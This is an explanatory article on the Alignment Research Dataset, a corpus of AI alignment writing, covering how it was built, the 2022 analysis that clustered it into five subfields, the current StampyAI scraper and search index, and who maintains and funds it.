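# The Alignment Research Dataset: collecting the AI alignment literature for search and training

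## What is the Alignment Research Dataset, and how was it first put together?

The Alignment Research Dataset is a machine-readable collection of writing about AI alignment. It holds the full text of forum posts, scientific papers, blog articles, books, reports, wiki entries and transcripts of talks, along with details such as author and date. Jan Kirchner, Logan Smith, Jacques Thibodeau, Kyle McDonell and Laria Reynolds released version 1.0 in June 2022 with the paper *Researching Alignment Research*. Volunteers at StampyAI, the group behind the question-and-answer site AISafety.info, later rewrote the software and now keep their own version, with different contents and counts.

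AI alignment is the attempt to make AI systems behave as people want. The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) takes this to mean that a system should do what people intend, cause no harmful side effects, and stay under human control. Much of the research appears outside journals. LessWrong is a community blog about reasoning on which AI has become a leading subject. The Alignment Forum is a smaller sister site for alignment research, and its posts also appear on LessWrong. arXiv is a free archive where scientists post papers, usually before peer review. The dataset's makers surveyed alignment researchers in spring 2022. *Results from a survey on tool use and workflows in alignment* reports that about half of those who answered published mainly on the Alignment Forum. Only 22 people answered, and the team had advertised the survey on the forums themselves, so the true share may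 well be lower.

Kirchner and colleagues write that alignment researchers use several media because this spreads ideas quickly, but that it also makes the field very hard for a newcomer to survey. The team started from the TAI Safety Bibliographic Database, which dated from early 2020, and many other lists of alignment papers had not been updated since about then. A bibliography also gives only titles and links, which are little use to a program that needs the texts. A later index of research agendas, *Shallow review of live agendas in alignment and safety*, still opens with the complaint that existing maps of the field are "mostly too old to guide you".

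The team wrote a scraper, a program that fetches web pages or files and extracts their text and details such as author and date. Other software can turn each document into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the text. Texts with similar meanings get similar numbers, so a computer can group documents by subject or find the ones closest to a question, even when they share no keywords. Kirchner and colleagues used embeddings to sort the field's literature into clusters, and the chatbot on AISafety.info uses them to find passages to base its answers on.

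### A by-product of AI Safety Camp

The dataset came from a group at the sixth AI Safety Camp, a programme in which small groups spend a few months on a safety project. The group's project was titled "Language Models as Tools for Alignment Research", and making a catalogue was not its original aim. Kirchner and Thibodeau were participants, and McDonell and Reynolds were mentors. Smith seems to have joined from outside, though the camp's project list has a question mark at that point.

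The group announced its plans in March 2022, in *A survey of tool use and workflows in alignment research*. It wanted a language model that would condense existing research into summaries or expand a rough outline into a full draft for the Alignment Forum. It also considered a brainstorming aid that would supply counterexamples and counterarguments. One reader wondered how well a model would summarise new posts after training on the Alignment Newsletter, a series of short summaries of alignment work. The group replied that it was already building a dataset of alignment texts and hoped to fine-tune GPT models on it, meaning to train existing models further on those texts. The collection was therefore first intended for training, and the group did not mention using it to map the field in the March announcement.

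The team said in *Results from a survey on tool use and workflows in alignment* that it wanted the data and software ready before much stronger models arrived, so that alignment researchers could make disproportionate use of a new model in the first six months after its release. The worry was that tools for speeding up alignment research would also speed up work on more capable AI. The team decided to keep most of the tools private and publish the dataset.

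Some of the money came from the Long-Term Future Fund, a grantmaker in the effective altruism movement that pays for work on AI risk and other long-run dangers. The paper credits the fund with supporting "JK and LR". JK is plainly Kirchner. LR could be Laria Reynolds, but it could also be Logan Smith, whose profile on Hugging Face, a site that hosts models and datasets, gives the name Logan Riggs Smith. Bergal, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *April 2023*, the fund's payout report, list three grants to members of the team for work on the dataset and on language-model tools:

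- $40,000 to Smith in January 2022, for language-model tools to aid alignment research
- $10,000 to Kirchner in May 2022, for the camp project
- $22,000 to Thibodeau in June 2022, for three more months on the dataset and an accompanying tool

Smith's grant slightly favors Riggs. The report leaves out 52 grantees at their own request, and Reynolds could be one of them.

According to the same report, the fund gave David Staley $3,000 in March 2023 to keep a copy of the dataset, among other things, in the Arctic World Archive for five years. Kirchner has continued to work on using AI for alignment research. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner had AI systems propose training methods against ten kinds of misbehaviour, including deception and sycophancy, and the best methods significantly reduced the failures.

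### What version 1.0 contains

The counts below come from the paper, and the total and percentages are calculated from them. According to the project's README, *AI Alignment Research Dataset* (2022), the counts describe the collection as of 4 June 2022.

| Source | Documents | Share of documents |
|---|---|---|
| LessWrong posts | 28,252 | 67.9% |
| Alignment Forum posts | 2,138 | 5.1% |
| arXiv papers, level-0 | 707 | 1.7% |
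| Other arXiv papers (comparison sets and later additions) | 7,300 | 17.5% |
| Blog articles | 1,326 | 3.2% |
| Wiki entries | 582 | 1.4% |
| Transcripts | 494 | 1.2% |
| Newsletter summaries | 420 | 1.0% |
| Reports | 372 | 0.9% |
| Books | 23 | 0.1% |
| Total | 41,614 | 100% |

This comes to about 53.6 million words, or 89 million tokens (the word fragments that language models read). That is roughly 1.7 tokens per word, compared with about 1.3 in ordinary English prose, probably because the papers contain formulas and leftover markup.

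Most of the documents come from LessWrong, which supplies thirteen for every Alignment Forum post and forty for every level-0 paper. (The paper's table lists 28,252 LessWrong posts, while its text gives 28,259.) Counting documents somewhat overstates LessWrong's share, because a two-paragraph post counts the same as a book. More importantly, people on LessWrong also write about probability, psychology, productivity and many other subjects, so the dataset's total of 41,614 documents is not a count of works on alignment. Without LessWrong and the supplementary arXiv papers, 6,062 documents remain. Kirchner and colleagues left LessWrong out of their own analysis of the field and used the Alignment Forum and arXiv.

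A level-0 article is an arXiv paper that the team judged to be alignment research. A level-1 article is a paper that a level-0 article cites but that the team did not judge to be alignment research. For example, if a level-0 paper on teaching an AI human preferences cites a standard paper on reinforcement learning, the standard paper goes into level-1. Level-1 is a useful comparison group because its papers share much of the vocabulary of alignment research but were mostly written with other aims.

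Level-1 does not mean "not alignment", however. The README describes a separate field that takes the value "pos" for papers a person has labelled as alignment research and "unlabeled" for the rest, with no value for papers that somebody has read and rejected. An alignment paper that nobody on the team happened to pick could therefore sit in level-1. (The README's numbering also runs on past 1, with level 2 for the citations of citations.)

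### How the team gathered the texts

The scraper fetched forum posts in bulk through GreaterWrong, an alternative website that shows the same posts as LessWrong and the Alignment Forum, and nobody read through them to decide which ones belonged. This was quick and required no judgment about what alignment is, but it also let in a lot of unrelated material. After the release, a team member extended the code to cover the Effective Altruism Forum, a related site with its own AI discussions, and put those posts in a separate file.

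The team chose which blogs to include, and the scraper collected all the articles on each one. It had separate code for WordPress blogs, Medium blogs and the website of the essayist Gwern Branwen, whose subjects range far beyond AI. The team also started on the blogs of Paul Christiano, a prominent alignment researcher, but stopped halfway after checking only a handful of posts and finding them already on the Alignment Forum. The same approach shows in the project's raw files, which include about fifty articles from Distill, an online machine learning journal. Several are about interpreting neural networks, a subject close to alignment, but others, such as "Why Momentum Really Works" and "How to Use t-SNE Effectively", are tutorials on unrelated subjects.

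People chose the arXiv papers, by contrast, one by one. The team started with the TAI Safety Bibliographic Database and added papers from other bibliographies, papers covered by the Alignment Newsletter, and papers its own members thought relevant. It was deliberately strict, preferring to miss an alignment paper rather than include an unrelated one. Because of this strictness and the age of the bibliographies, there was a gap in the most recent years. The team later filled it using a classifier, a program that scores how closely a paper resembles the hand-picked ones. The papers added this way are the "later additions" in the table. Users who want only texts that people chose as alignment research can use level-0.

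The team used different tools to convert different formats into plain text. Authors usually give arXiv a paper's LaTeX source, the marked-up text from which a computer typesets the pages. The team converted this source, as well as the ebooks, with pandoc, a program that translates between document formats. Many reports exist only as PDFs, which are harder to convert because a PDF records where each character sits on the page but often not which characters form a heading, a paragraph or a footnote. The team converted these with grobid, a program that reconstructs the structure of scholarly PDFs.

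The team transcribed recordings of talks and interviews with otter.ai, an automatic transcription service, then paid people to correct the results. The corrections were unfinished at the release, and the team used the README to ask for volunteers to help. Some of the 494 transcripts therefore probably still contained speech-recognition errors, which tend to be most common in names and technical terms. The newsletter summaries needed no such cleanup because they were already in a spreadsheet, one row per summary. The scraper's code for wikis covered Arbital, a site of explanatory articles on mathematics and alignment, and the question-and-answer entries of Stampy, the project that became AISafety.info.

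The result is a single JSON Lines file, in which each line is one document with named fields. The text is in Markdown, a light notation for headings, links and emphasis. An arXiv paper has fields for its abstract, subject categories and bibliography, which a transcript lacks. According to the README, users should write code that can handle missing fields.

### How to cite it

The paper has two titles. Its arXiv listing uses *Researching Alignment Research: Unsupervised Analysis*, and the PDF uses *Understanding AI Alignment Research: A Systematic Analysis*. The authors submitted it on 6 June 2022.

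The project's recommended citation adds to the confusion. It uses the PDF's title, misspells McDonell as "McDonnell", and gives the arXiv number as 2022.4338861 instead of 2206.02841. The number it gives can't be right because arXiv numbers from this period start with a two-digit year and a two-digit month, followed by five digits, so "2022" would mean the 22nd month of 2020.

The mistake goes back to the README of version 1.0. It reappears in the README of the later scraper (StampyAI's *alignment research dataset*) and in the description of the later data on Hugging Face (*AI Alignment Research Dataset*). The tag at the top of that Hugging Face page (StampyAI's *alignment-research-dataset*) has the correct number. A safe citation names Kirchner, Smith, Thibodeau, McDonell and Reynolds (2022), with the title from the arXiv listing and the number 2206.02841. It should also state which version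 of the data the user worked with, because the paper describes only version 1.0.

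## What did its makers learn from analysing the collection in 2022?

Kirchner and colleagues used version 1.0 to map alignment research as it stood in mid-2022, covering only Alignment Forum posts and level-0 arXiv papers. They concluded that the field was growing quickly and had split into five subfields, and that the most theoretical of these had little contact with applied work. The full analysis is in *Researching Alignment Research*. A shorter version appeared on LessWrong as *A descriptive, not prescriptive, overview of current AI Alignment Research*, where readers questioned the team about its methods.

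### How the team grouped the articles

The team first made an embedding of each article with SPECTER, a model from the Allen Institute for AI. SPECTER takes a paper's title and abstract and returns 768 numbers. Forum posts have no abstract, so the team used their first paragraphs instead.

Cohan, Feldman and colleagues (2020), in *SPECTER*, trained the model on citations. Each training example consists of a paper, a second paper that it cites, and a third that it does not cite. The penalty for each example is

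max(distance to the cited paper − distance to the uncited paper + 1, 0)

and training makes the penalty as small as possible. Suppose the cited paper lies at a distance of 3. An uncited paper at a distance of 5 causes no penalty, because 3 − 5 + 1 is below zero. An uncited paper at 3.5 causes a penalty of 0.5, and the next training step moves it further off. After about 684,000 examples, papers that cite each other tend to lie close together. SPECTER needs no citations once training is over, so it can also place a new paper that nobody has cited yet.

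The team then sorted the embeddings into groups with k-means. The user picks the number of groups, k, and the program places k centres among the embeddings. It assigns each article to the nearest centre, moves each centre to the average position of its articles, and repeats both steps until nothing changes. This is meant to minimise the sum of the squared distances between articles and their centres, but the program can stop at an arrangement that isn't the best.

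To plot the 768-dimensional data, the team used UMAP, a program that places points on a flat surface and tries to keep close neighbours close. One LessWrong reader thought the team had clustered these flattened points and worried that this had lost information. The team replied that it had clustered in all 768 dimensions. The clusters overlap slightly in the plot, which couldn't happen if k-means had used only the two plotted coordinates. The reader accepted this, but had also noticed that one direction on the map followed writing style, from academic to blog-like, and that the other may have followed time. SPECTER was trained on scientific papers, and the team itself listed formatting differences between arXiv papers and forum posts as a source of bias. Some of the distance between two articles may therefore reflect where they were published.

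### The five clusters

| Label | Articles | Share | Subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent alignment | 567 | 17.7% | Systems that act in an environment, usually trained by trial and reward (reinforcement learning) |
| Alignment foundations | 988 | 30.9% | Formal concepts on which other alignment research could build |
| Tool alignment | 593 | 18.5% | Systems that turn an input into an output, such as large language models |
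| AI governance | 383 | 12.0% | The politics, economics and ethics of the transition to advanced AI |
| Value alignment | 670 | 20.9% | Working out what people prefer, and stopping AI systems from acting against it |

The sizes add up to 3,201, but version 1.0 has only 2,845 Alignment Forum posts and level-0 papers (2,138 and 707), and no single source in the dataset has 356 documents to make up the difference. The team may have clustered an earlier copy, or one with different filtering, so the shares are best read as approximate.

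Most of the work in alignment foundations appeared on the Alignment Forum. This is less distinctive than it sounds, because three quarters of the 2,845 articles were forum posts. The other four clusters hold 2,213 articles between them. Even if every arXiv paper and all 356 unexplained documents belonged to those four, forum posts would still make up 52% of them. (Any one of the four could still consist mainly of arXiv papers.)

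The team also looked at how far a few people dominated each cluster. It used the Gini coefficient, which economists use to measure inequality of income. For n authors, where author i has written xᵢ articles and the average is x̄, the formula is

G = Σᵢ Σⱼ |xᵢ − xⱼ| / (2n²x̄)

A value of 0 means that everyone wrote the same number of articles, and values near 1 mean that one person wrote nearly all of them. For example, if three authors wrote 1, 1 and 10 articles, the average is 4. The third author differs from each of the others by 9, and the sum counts every pair twice, so the numerator is 36. The denominator is 2 × 3² × 4 = 72, so G is 0.5.

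Alignment foundations had the highest inequality of the five. According to the team, it also contained most of the field's seminal work and was largely disconnected from agent alignment and tool alignment. The team took this as support for an existing complaint that foundations research was insular and came from comparatively few people.

The inequality could partly come from counting each forum post as an article. Riedel and Deibel warn in *TAI Safety Bibliographic Database*, which the team used to start its arXiv collection, that a typical blog post is a smaller unit of research than a typical paper. The Gini coefficient counts both as one article. If the third author in the example had published a single argument in ten instalments, counting them as one article would be just as reasonable, and G would drop from 0.5 to 0.

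### How unbiased was the map?

The summary of the LessWrong post calls the analysis "unbiased", but the team later says "comparatively" unbiased and lists the remaining biases in a footnote. Besides the formatting problem, some topics may be missing because researchers consider them too dangerous to publish on, and counting articles favours questions that are easy to write about.

The team argued that other maps of the field start from somebody's opinion of how to divide it, and that a map made from the texts could serve as a baseline for them. A funder might find a neglected area where the maps disagreed. This argument has some merit, since k-means had no list of subfields to work from. It had no author names either, yet the most prolific authors differed strongly from cluster to cluster, except for Stuart Armstrong, who was prolific in all five. The clusters probably follow real differences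 in what people work on, or at least in how they write.

The number five has much weaker support. The team chose it with the elbow method: they ran k-means for several values of k, plotted the remaining error, and picked the point where the curve stops falling steeply. *Stop using the elbow criterion for k-means* (Schubert, 2022) shows that this curve looks much the same for data with clusters and data without. Schubert tried several automatic versions of the method on artificial data. They all worked on three well-separated clusters, but they usually reported four or five clusters on evenly scattered points that had none. An elbow at five is therefore little evidence that alignment research had five parts in 2022 rather than three or twelve.

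K-means also has to assign every article to a cluster. *AI Safety Landscape*, a later attempt at an automatic map by moiri-gamboni, used HDBSCAN, which can leave documents out. It found 153 clusters among 112,313 arXiv papers on AI, and about half of the papers fitted none of them. The result doesn't carry over directly, because those papers covered all of AI and moiri-gamboni suspected that the settings needed more work, but it shows how much the choice of method can matter. A LessWrong reader had suggested that the team try a Gaussian mixture model, which allows clusters of different shapes, but the team did not address this in its reply.

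The team also labelled the clusters themselves, by skimming articles in each one and considering what its main authors usually wrote about. They called the descriptions "putative". Because the labels drew on knowledge of the authors, differences between authors can't be used to check whether the labels are right. *Ten Hard Problems in Artificial Intelligence We Must Get Right* (2024), by other researchers, nevertheless uses the five clusters as its outline of alignment research. It puts interpretability, the study of what happens inside a neural network, under tool alignment, which readers might not guess from the labels alone.

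The biggest human choice was the team's "very conservative" selection of arXiv papers, made before any computing. Riedel and Deibel had included a paper in their bibliography only if concern about the safety of very powerful AI had motivated it, and left out any paper that someone would probably have written anyway. They call this judgement "inherently subjective". The clustering could sort only the selected papers, so it could not find a subfield on arXiv that the compilers did not recognise as alignment research.

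### The missing arXiv papers

In its first count, the team found rapid growth on the Alignment Forum but a fall in arXiv papers after 2019. The fall surprised the team, which attributed it to the outdated bibliographies used to build its collection.

That explanation is probably right for most of the fall, but a drop had already appeared in the bibliography that Riedel and Deibel released in December 2020 (Kirchner and colleagues date it to early 2020). Riedel and Deibel counted 73 technical safety papers from safety-focused organisations in 2019 and only 50 in 2020. Across all organisations the fall was smaller, from 92 to 82. They pointed out that recent papers are harder to find, partly because a review article can't list papers that came out after it. But the number of papers on governance and strategy did not fall, and they had no convincing explanation for the difference.

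Kirchner and colleagues filled the gap with a logistic regression, a classifier that multiplies each of the 768 numbers by a weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a score between 0 and 100%. They trained it to tell level-0 papers from level-1 papers, using 80% of the papers and keeping the rest for testing. They then scored the papers in cs.AI, arXiv's section for artificial intelligence, and accepted those above 75%. They had chosen that cutoff by looking at the scores of Alignment Forum posts and skimming papers. This added 4,621 papers to the 707 that people had chosen, and the arXiv count now rose steeply. Hand-picked papers made up only 13% of the new total.

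On the test papers, the classifier had an AUC (area under the curve) of 0.75. This means that, given one random level-0 paper and one random level-1 paper, the classifier scores the level-0 paper higher 75% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

This does not show how many of the 4,621 papers are about alignment, which depends on how rare alignment papers are in cs.AI and how many other papers pass the cutoff. As an invented example, suppose cs.AI has 50,000 papers, of which 1,000 are about alignment, and the classifier accepts half of those 1,000. If it also accepts 5% of the other 49,000, it adds 2,450 wrong papers to the 500 right ones, and only 17% of the additions are about alignment. If it accepts 1% of the others, it adds 490 wrong papers, and about half of the additions are about alignment. Both cases are compatible with an AUC of about 0.75.

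Saito and Rehmsmeier (2015), in *The Precision-Recall Plot Is More Informative than the ROC Plot*, warn that the ROC curve, which the AUC summarises, can mislead when unwanted items far outnumber wanted ones. *The Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) should replace the ROC AUC* calls the AUC "completely uninformative" about precision, the share of accepted items that belong. The 75% cutoff doesn't give the precision either, because a score of 75% reflects the mix of papers in training, and alignment papers are surely much rarer in cs.AI than in the training data.

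The team also tried the classifier on papers from unrelated fields, including quantum physics, and it rejected them. This was an easy test, because papers on quantum physics share hardly any vocabulary with alignment research. The difficult cases are cs.AI papers on robustness or reinforcement learning that were written for other reasons, since the motive often doesn't show in the abstract. *RAFT* (Alex, Lifland and colleagues, 2021) turned the Riedel and Deibel bibliography into a test of this judgement, with 50 labelled training examples. Crowd workers scored 0.609 and the language model GPT-3 scored 0.656 on F1, which has a maximum of 1 and rewards both finding the right papers and avoiding wrong ones. The workers weren't specialists and GPT-3 is long out of date, but the distinction between alignment papers and others was clearly hard to reproduce from examples.

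The team's test of the classifier was harder than it had to be. SPECTER places a paper close to the papers it cites, and level-1 consists of papers that level-0 papers cite, so the classifier had to separate texts that the embedding had placed close together. A high score for an unlabelled alignment paper in level-1 would also count as a mistake. The classifier may well have done better on ordinary cs.AI papers than 0.75 suggests. The team could have checked this roughly by reading a random hundred of the 4,621. Users can filter the papers more strictly than the team did, because according to *AI Alignment Research Dataset* each arXiv record has a field for the classifier's score.

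The new growth curve also needs some caution. If the classifier wrongly accepts 2% of papers, and cs.AI grows from 10,000 papers a year to 20,000 (again, invented figures), the wrong additions double from 200 to 400 even if alignment research doesn't grow. moiri-gamboni also searched only cs.AI and later called this "a major mistake", because many safety papers appear only in cs.LG, the machine learning section.

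One reader asked whether the five clusters would still hold with the new papers, which the team had added after clustering. The team answered that it had redrawn the UMAP plot with the additions and that the old clusters still occupied distinct regions, though they might look slightly different if it ran k-means again. The redrawn plot is weak evidence, because the original articles kept the same 768 numbers and would probably stay together whatever the team added. Running k-means again would have been a better test, as the new papers outnumbered the 3,201 old articles and could have moved the cluster centres. The team did notice that the additions seemed to fill some of the gap between alignment foundations and agent alignment. Part of the isolation it had reported may therefore have come from the papers it had failed to collect.

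### Growth and mapping since 2022

Later counts show that the field has grown. *Whose Safety?* (2026) counted AI safety papers at a set of research venues and found 34 in 2020, or 0.5% of all accepted papers, and 1,282 in 2025, or 6.4%. The number more than tripled between 2023 and 2024, from 160 to 580. Most of the safety papers at those venues therefore came out after the team made its map.

Newer surveys have mostly not followed its method. *Methodology*, from the 2025 edition of the Shallow Review, an annual index of research agendas, reports that automated clustering was tried "but it wasn't very good". The work was instead sorted by hand into about 70 agendas, with language models used for some early filtering. *i had claude read every ai safety paper since 2020* describes a 2026 database that started from about 350 papers. Its maker gathered some 8,000 others that cited at least three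 of them, then had the language model Claude pick out about 3,000 as safety research and read them. A model that reads whole papers can pick up far more than a weighted sum of 768 numbers, but the maker concedes that the collection still leans towards the original 350.

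## How does the current scraper work, and who maintains it?

The StampyAI volunteers' scraper can run repeatedly, adding only new material each time, whereas version 1.0 was a one-time collection. The volunteers also put quality ahead of quantity, and take only "selected posts" from LessWrong and the Effective Altruism Forum.

### The path of a LessWrong post

Suppose someone publishes a LessWrong post on deceptive AI, and a volunteer then runs the command that fetches new posts from the site. The project's GitHub README, *AI Alignment Research Dataset*, describes what happens next.

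The scraper first lists the keys, usually web addresses, of the articles already in its database. It simplifies the addresses, presumably so that a trailing slash doesn't make an old post look new. It then gets a list of posts to process and skips any whose key is already listed. This makes regular runs practical, because only new posts need processing. The scraper can also pause between posts to stay within a site's limit on requests.

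The post on deceptive AI isn't in the database yet, so the scraper extracts its text and details and builds a record with seven required fields:

| Field | Content |
|---|---|
| id | A string that identifies the document |
| source | Where the document comes from, here LessWrong |
| title | The title |
| authors | A list of names |
| text | The full text |
| url | A working link to the text |
| date_published | The publication date, in UTC |

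Every record has these seven fields, which was not guaranteed in version 1.0. The Hugging Face description, *AI Alignment Research Dataset*, lists 19 more that are optional. For a forum post, these include karma (the site's score from readers' votes), tags, word count and number of comments.

The comments themselves are missing, although they contain much of the criticism of forum posts. The first team's separate file of Effective Altruism Forum posts did include comments, according to the discussion under *A descriptive, not prescriptive, overview of current AI Alignment Research*.

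The scraper saves the finished record in a MySQL database if the record passes some checks. For example, it must have the required fields, and if the database already has the article, the new copy must differ from the old one. The scraper skips posts it has already processed, so it's unclear how an edited post would reach that comparison. Some sources may have their own way to avoid the skip. Otherwise, the database would keep the first version of a post even after its author had corrected it.

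### From the database to the search index

A separate command prepares the text for searching. It splits each document into chunks, short passages that the chatbot can retrieve one at a time, and makes an embedding of each chunk with a model from Voyage AI. It then uploads the embeddings to Pinecone, an online vector database that returns the passages closest to a query. A question can therefore match a paragraph anywhere in a long report, which wasn't possible with SPECTER's embeddings of titles and abstracts.

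Each embedding in the Pinecone index has 1,536 numbers, and Pinecone compares a question's embedding a with a chunk's embedding b using the dot product:

a · b = a₁b₁ + a₂b₂ + … + a₁₅₃₆b₁₅₃₆

If each embedding had only two numbers, a question at (0.6, 0.8) and a chunk at (0.8, 0.6) would have a dot product of 0.48 + 0.48 = 0.96. The same question and a chunk at (0.8, −0.6) would have a dot product of 0.48 − 0.48 = 0, so Pinecone would return the first chunk. All three embeddings have length 1, so each dot product equals the cosine of the angle between the two embeddings and measures only how closely they point in the same direction.

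By default the command handles only new or changed entries. A volunteer can force it to redo a whole source, but the README advises against doing this for all sources at once, probably because embedding thousands of long documents takes time and money. Changing the embedding model would still require redoing every source, since embeddings from two different models can't be compared.

### Which texts get in

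The scraper selects posts from LessWrong and the Effective Altruism Forum by their tags, the subject labels that authors and readers attach to them. The maintainers keep the required tags in a configuration file. If they change the rules, they can run a cleanup script that finds existing posts that don't meet the current rules, marks them as invalid, and sets them for removal from Pinecone. A dry-run option shows what the script would do without changing the database. Because the script marks posts instead of deleting them, maintainers can probably restore them without scraping the site again if they reverse a rule change.

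Selecting posts by tag saves work because no volunteer has to read them first, but the quality of the selection depends on the quality of the tagging. A hypothetical rule that selected posts solely by the tag "AI" would include a post about using a chatbot to plan meals and miss an important post on decision theory that nobody had tagged as AI.

"Quality over quantity" fairly describes the volunteers' change to how they collect from the two forums, but it fits the other sources less well. The scraper still collects everything from 17 blogs and organisation websites, including Gwern Branwen's wide-ranging site and Import AI, Jack Clark's newsletter on AI in general. It also collects videos by playlist or channel, including those from AI Explained, a YouTube channel that covers AI news well beyond alignment.

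Some documents, such as a single report or an ebook, don't belong to a site worth scraping whole. The volunteers list these in Google Sheets. They start with a messy sheet of links and notes, and what the README calls "a magical script" fills in the fields and produces a clean sheet. The scraper assumes that the clean sheet has every required field and that every link leads to a valid document, so an error there would probably end up in the dataset. The code also reads a table on Airtable, another online service, but the README only links to the table and includes a reminder to document the procedure.

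### Adding a source

Anyone can suggest a document or site through an online form. Adding a whole website takes some programming, though often very little. If the scraper already handles that type of site, the contributor adds one entry to the relevant module.

To add a new type of site, the contributor writes a subclass of AlignmentDataset, the Python class behind every source. The subclass inherits code that skips old items, pauses between requests and saves the results, so the contributor usually writes only the code that lists the site's items, gets each item's key and turns each item into an article. The contributor then creates an instance of the subclass and adds it to a registry, where the main program looks for sources. This improves on a one-time collection because each source keeps supplying new texts as long as the site's layout stays the same and somebody runs the scraper.

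### The copy on Hugging Face

Most people will download the data from Hugging Face, either in full or one source at a time. The description there lists 14,271 documents and 471,644,446 bytes (about 472 MB). The sizes below come from a saved copy of StampyAI's file list on the same site, probably from August 2024. The total and percentages are calculated from those sizes.

| Source | Size | Share |
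|---|---|---|
| arXiv papers | 117 MB | 26.6% |
| Alignment Forum posts | 80.2 MB | 18.2% |
| Single documents | 69.8 MB | 15.9% |
| LessWrong, selected posts | 56.4 MB | 12.8% |
| Blogs and organisation websites | 56 MB | 12.7% |
| Effective Altruism Forum, selected posts | 28.7 MB | 6.5% |
| YouTube | 21.1 MB | 4.8% |
| Five smaller files | 10.7 MB | 2.4% |
| Total | 439.9 MB | 100% |

(The smaller files hold Arbital entries, Distill articles, the AISafety.info answers, an online book on modelling agents, and the readings for AGI Safety Fundamentals, an introductory course.)

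The total is lower than the 485 MB the description gives for the full download. A volunteer has to run a command to update the description's figures after each change, and in the saved copy the description is about three months older than the newest files. The count of 14,271 may therefore describe a slightly earlier version of the data.

Version 1.0 had 41,614 documents, almost three times as many. Replacing its 28,252 LessWrong posts with a selection explains only part of the drop. Without LessWrong, version 1.0 had 13,362 documents. If the volunteers had kept them all, the selected posts from both forums and the documents from every new source would total only 909. The two forum files come to 85 MB, so each post would have to average about 94 kB, or some 15,000 words, which is far too long for a typical post. The volunteers must have removed other material too, most likely the 7,300 supplementary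 arXiv papers, since they wanted quality and had little reason to keep them.

The dataset has fewer documents than version 1.0 but may contain more text. At about six bytes per English word, 472 MB would be 79 million words. Even if a quarter of it were markup, links and other details, 59 million words would remain, compared with 53.6 million in version 1.0. The average document is now several times longer, as expected after the removal of thousands of short posts.

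The newer version's fields on Hugging Face don't include the citation levels, human labels and classifier scores that version 1.0 gave for arXiv papers. Anyone who wants to separate hand-picked papers from the rest, or to repeat the 2022 analysis, still needs version 1.0.

### How current is it?

The GitHub README describes the Hugging Face copy as the most current version of the dataset. This is no longer a safe guide. In the saved file list, nine of the twelve data files are nine months old, while those for blogs, YouTube and AGI Safety Fundamentals are a year old. If the list dates from August 2024, the last uploads took place around November 2023, and the blog and video files had not changed since about August of that year. (There is some doubt about the date of the saved list. If it dates from November 2025, the last uploads took place around February 2025.)

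One of the people working on the code wrote on LessWrong in 2026 that the Hugging Face copy was out of date. The developer had held off updating it for reasons that seemed silly in hindsight, and thought the code was now more useful than the download. Collecting comments was still on the to-do list. The developer also admitted being the main bottleneck and hoped to return to the work, but wouldn't promise to.

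Because the field is growing so fast, a copy that stops in late 2023 misses most of the papers counted in *Whose Safety?*.

The database behind the chatbot could be much more up to date than the Hugging Face download. The scraper writes to MySQL and the search index takes its texts from there, so neither depends on anyone uploading files to Hugging Face. *Volunteer projects*, a page from a preview version of AISafety.com, partly supports this. The page was last updated on 24 March 2026, and its entry for the dataset says the project "regularly scrapes all major sources of alignment data". But the entry doesn't give the date of the latest run, and its next sentence is "Currently needs someone to maintain it."

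The same entry gives the project's status as "Active", with Olivier Coutu as the contact. The page, which lists 34 projects, also uses the labels "Paused" and "Seeking owner", but it evidently uses "Active" loosely. Stampede, a chatbot for the community's Discord server, is also "Active", though it needs "a new dev to take over". Most likely, the dataset's software still runs at least some of the time, but nobody is clearly responsible for fixing it when it breaks. A related plan to record conversations between researchers and add them to a training dataset is on hold.

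Taking over the scraper would take a newcomer a fair amount of work. The full system needs credentials for Pinecone, Voyage AI, OpenAI, Google Cloud, YouTube and Coda, the service where the AISafety.info volunteers keep their answers. According to the README, Google's procedure is "complicated and prone to arbitrary changes". A new maintainer would also need the owners' permission to edit the project's spreadsheets.

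### The organisations around the dataset

The GitHub README names StampyAI, or AI Safety Info, as the maintainer. Behind it is a loose network of volunteers in which the same people work on several projects. Alignment Ecosystem Development is a nonprofit and volunteer community that supports many of them. On its donation page, Alignment Ecosystem Development describes its work as building and maintaining infrastructure for people concerned with existential risk from AI. Its current key projects include two websites with confusingly similar names:

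- AISafety.info is the question-and-answer site with the chatbot. Rob Miles, who makes videos about AI safety, started it.
- AISafety.com is a directory of courses, jobs, events, funders and communities. It also publishes the list of volunteer projects.

The organisations involved are hard to separate. In its fundraiser, Alignment Ecosystem Development (2024) called both websites close partner projects rather than its own. An organiser called plex, who has worked on more than a dozen AI safety projects, wrote in an Effective Altruism Forum comment about self-funding this work for years, credited it with producing both websites, and mentioned the dataset as one that "we maintain".

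AISafety.com has a similarly mixed history. The site adapted several of its lists from Alignment Ecosystem Development. Its launch post, *AISafety.com*, credits Søren Elverlin as project owner and funder and plex as one of the volunteers. *About us*, from a preview version of the site, lists Elverlin as the project lead and plex as the founder and an advisor.

Someone who finds an error in the dataset can look for the code in StampyAI's repository and find a person to contact in the project list. A grant to one of these organisations would not necessarily help the dataset.

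### Who pays for the work?

Most of the people involved are unpaid. Alignment Ecosystem Development had mostly funded itself before its 2024 fundraiser, which was meant to let some volunteers work full-time. The fundraiser's page shows $13,965, much less than a year's salary in most rich countries.

Larger sums have come through the Survival and Flourishing Fund, whose evaluators advise the investor Jaan Tallinn on which grants to make. The fund's *SFF-2024 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2024) lists a recommendation of $47,000 for the general support of AI Safety Info. The fund had already awarded the project a $60,000 speculation grant, which is an advance made before the evaluators finish. Since the fund counts such advances towards the recommended amount, AI Safety Info probably received $60,000 from that round, not $107,000.

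A year later, the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) recommended $91,000 for Alignment Ecosystem Development, including a $10,000 advance. The announcement has no separate entry for AI Safety Info. In both years the money was to go through Ashgro, a charity that receives grants on behalf of other projects.

Neither grant mentions the dataset. *About us* says that AISafety.com runs on about $100,000 a year from the same fund, which pays for one full-time salary, one part-time salary, and costs such as hosting. The similar amounts suggest that this is largely the $91,000 that went to Alignment Ecosystem Development. If so, there can't be much left to pay someone to maintain the scraper.

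## What has the dataset been used for, and how well has it worked?

People have used the dataset mainly for search. The earliest tools found posts similar to a given post, and later ones found passages that a chatbot could use to write an answer. The original plan was to train a model on the collection, but this seems to have been less common than search, and recent experiments give some reason to be careful about such training.

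### The 2022 prototypes

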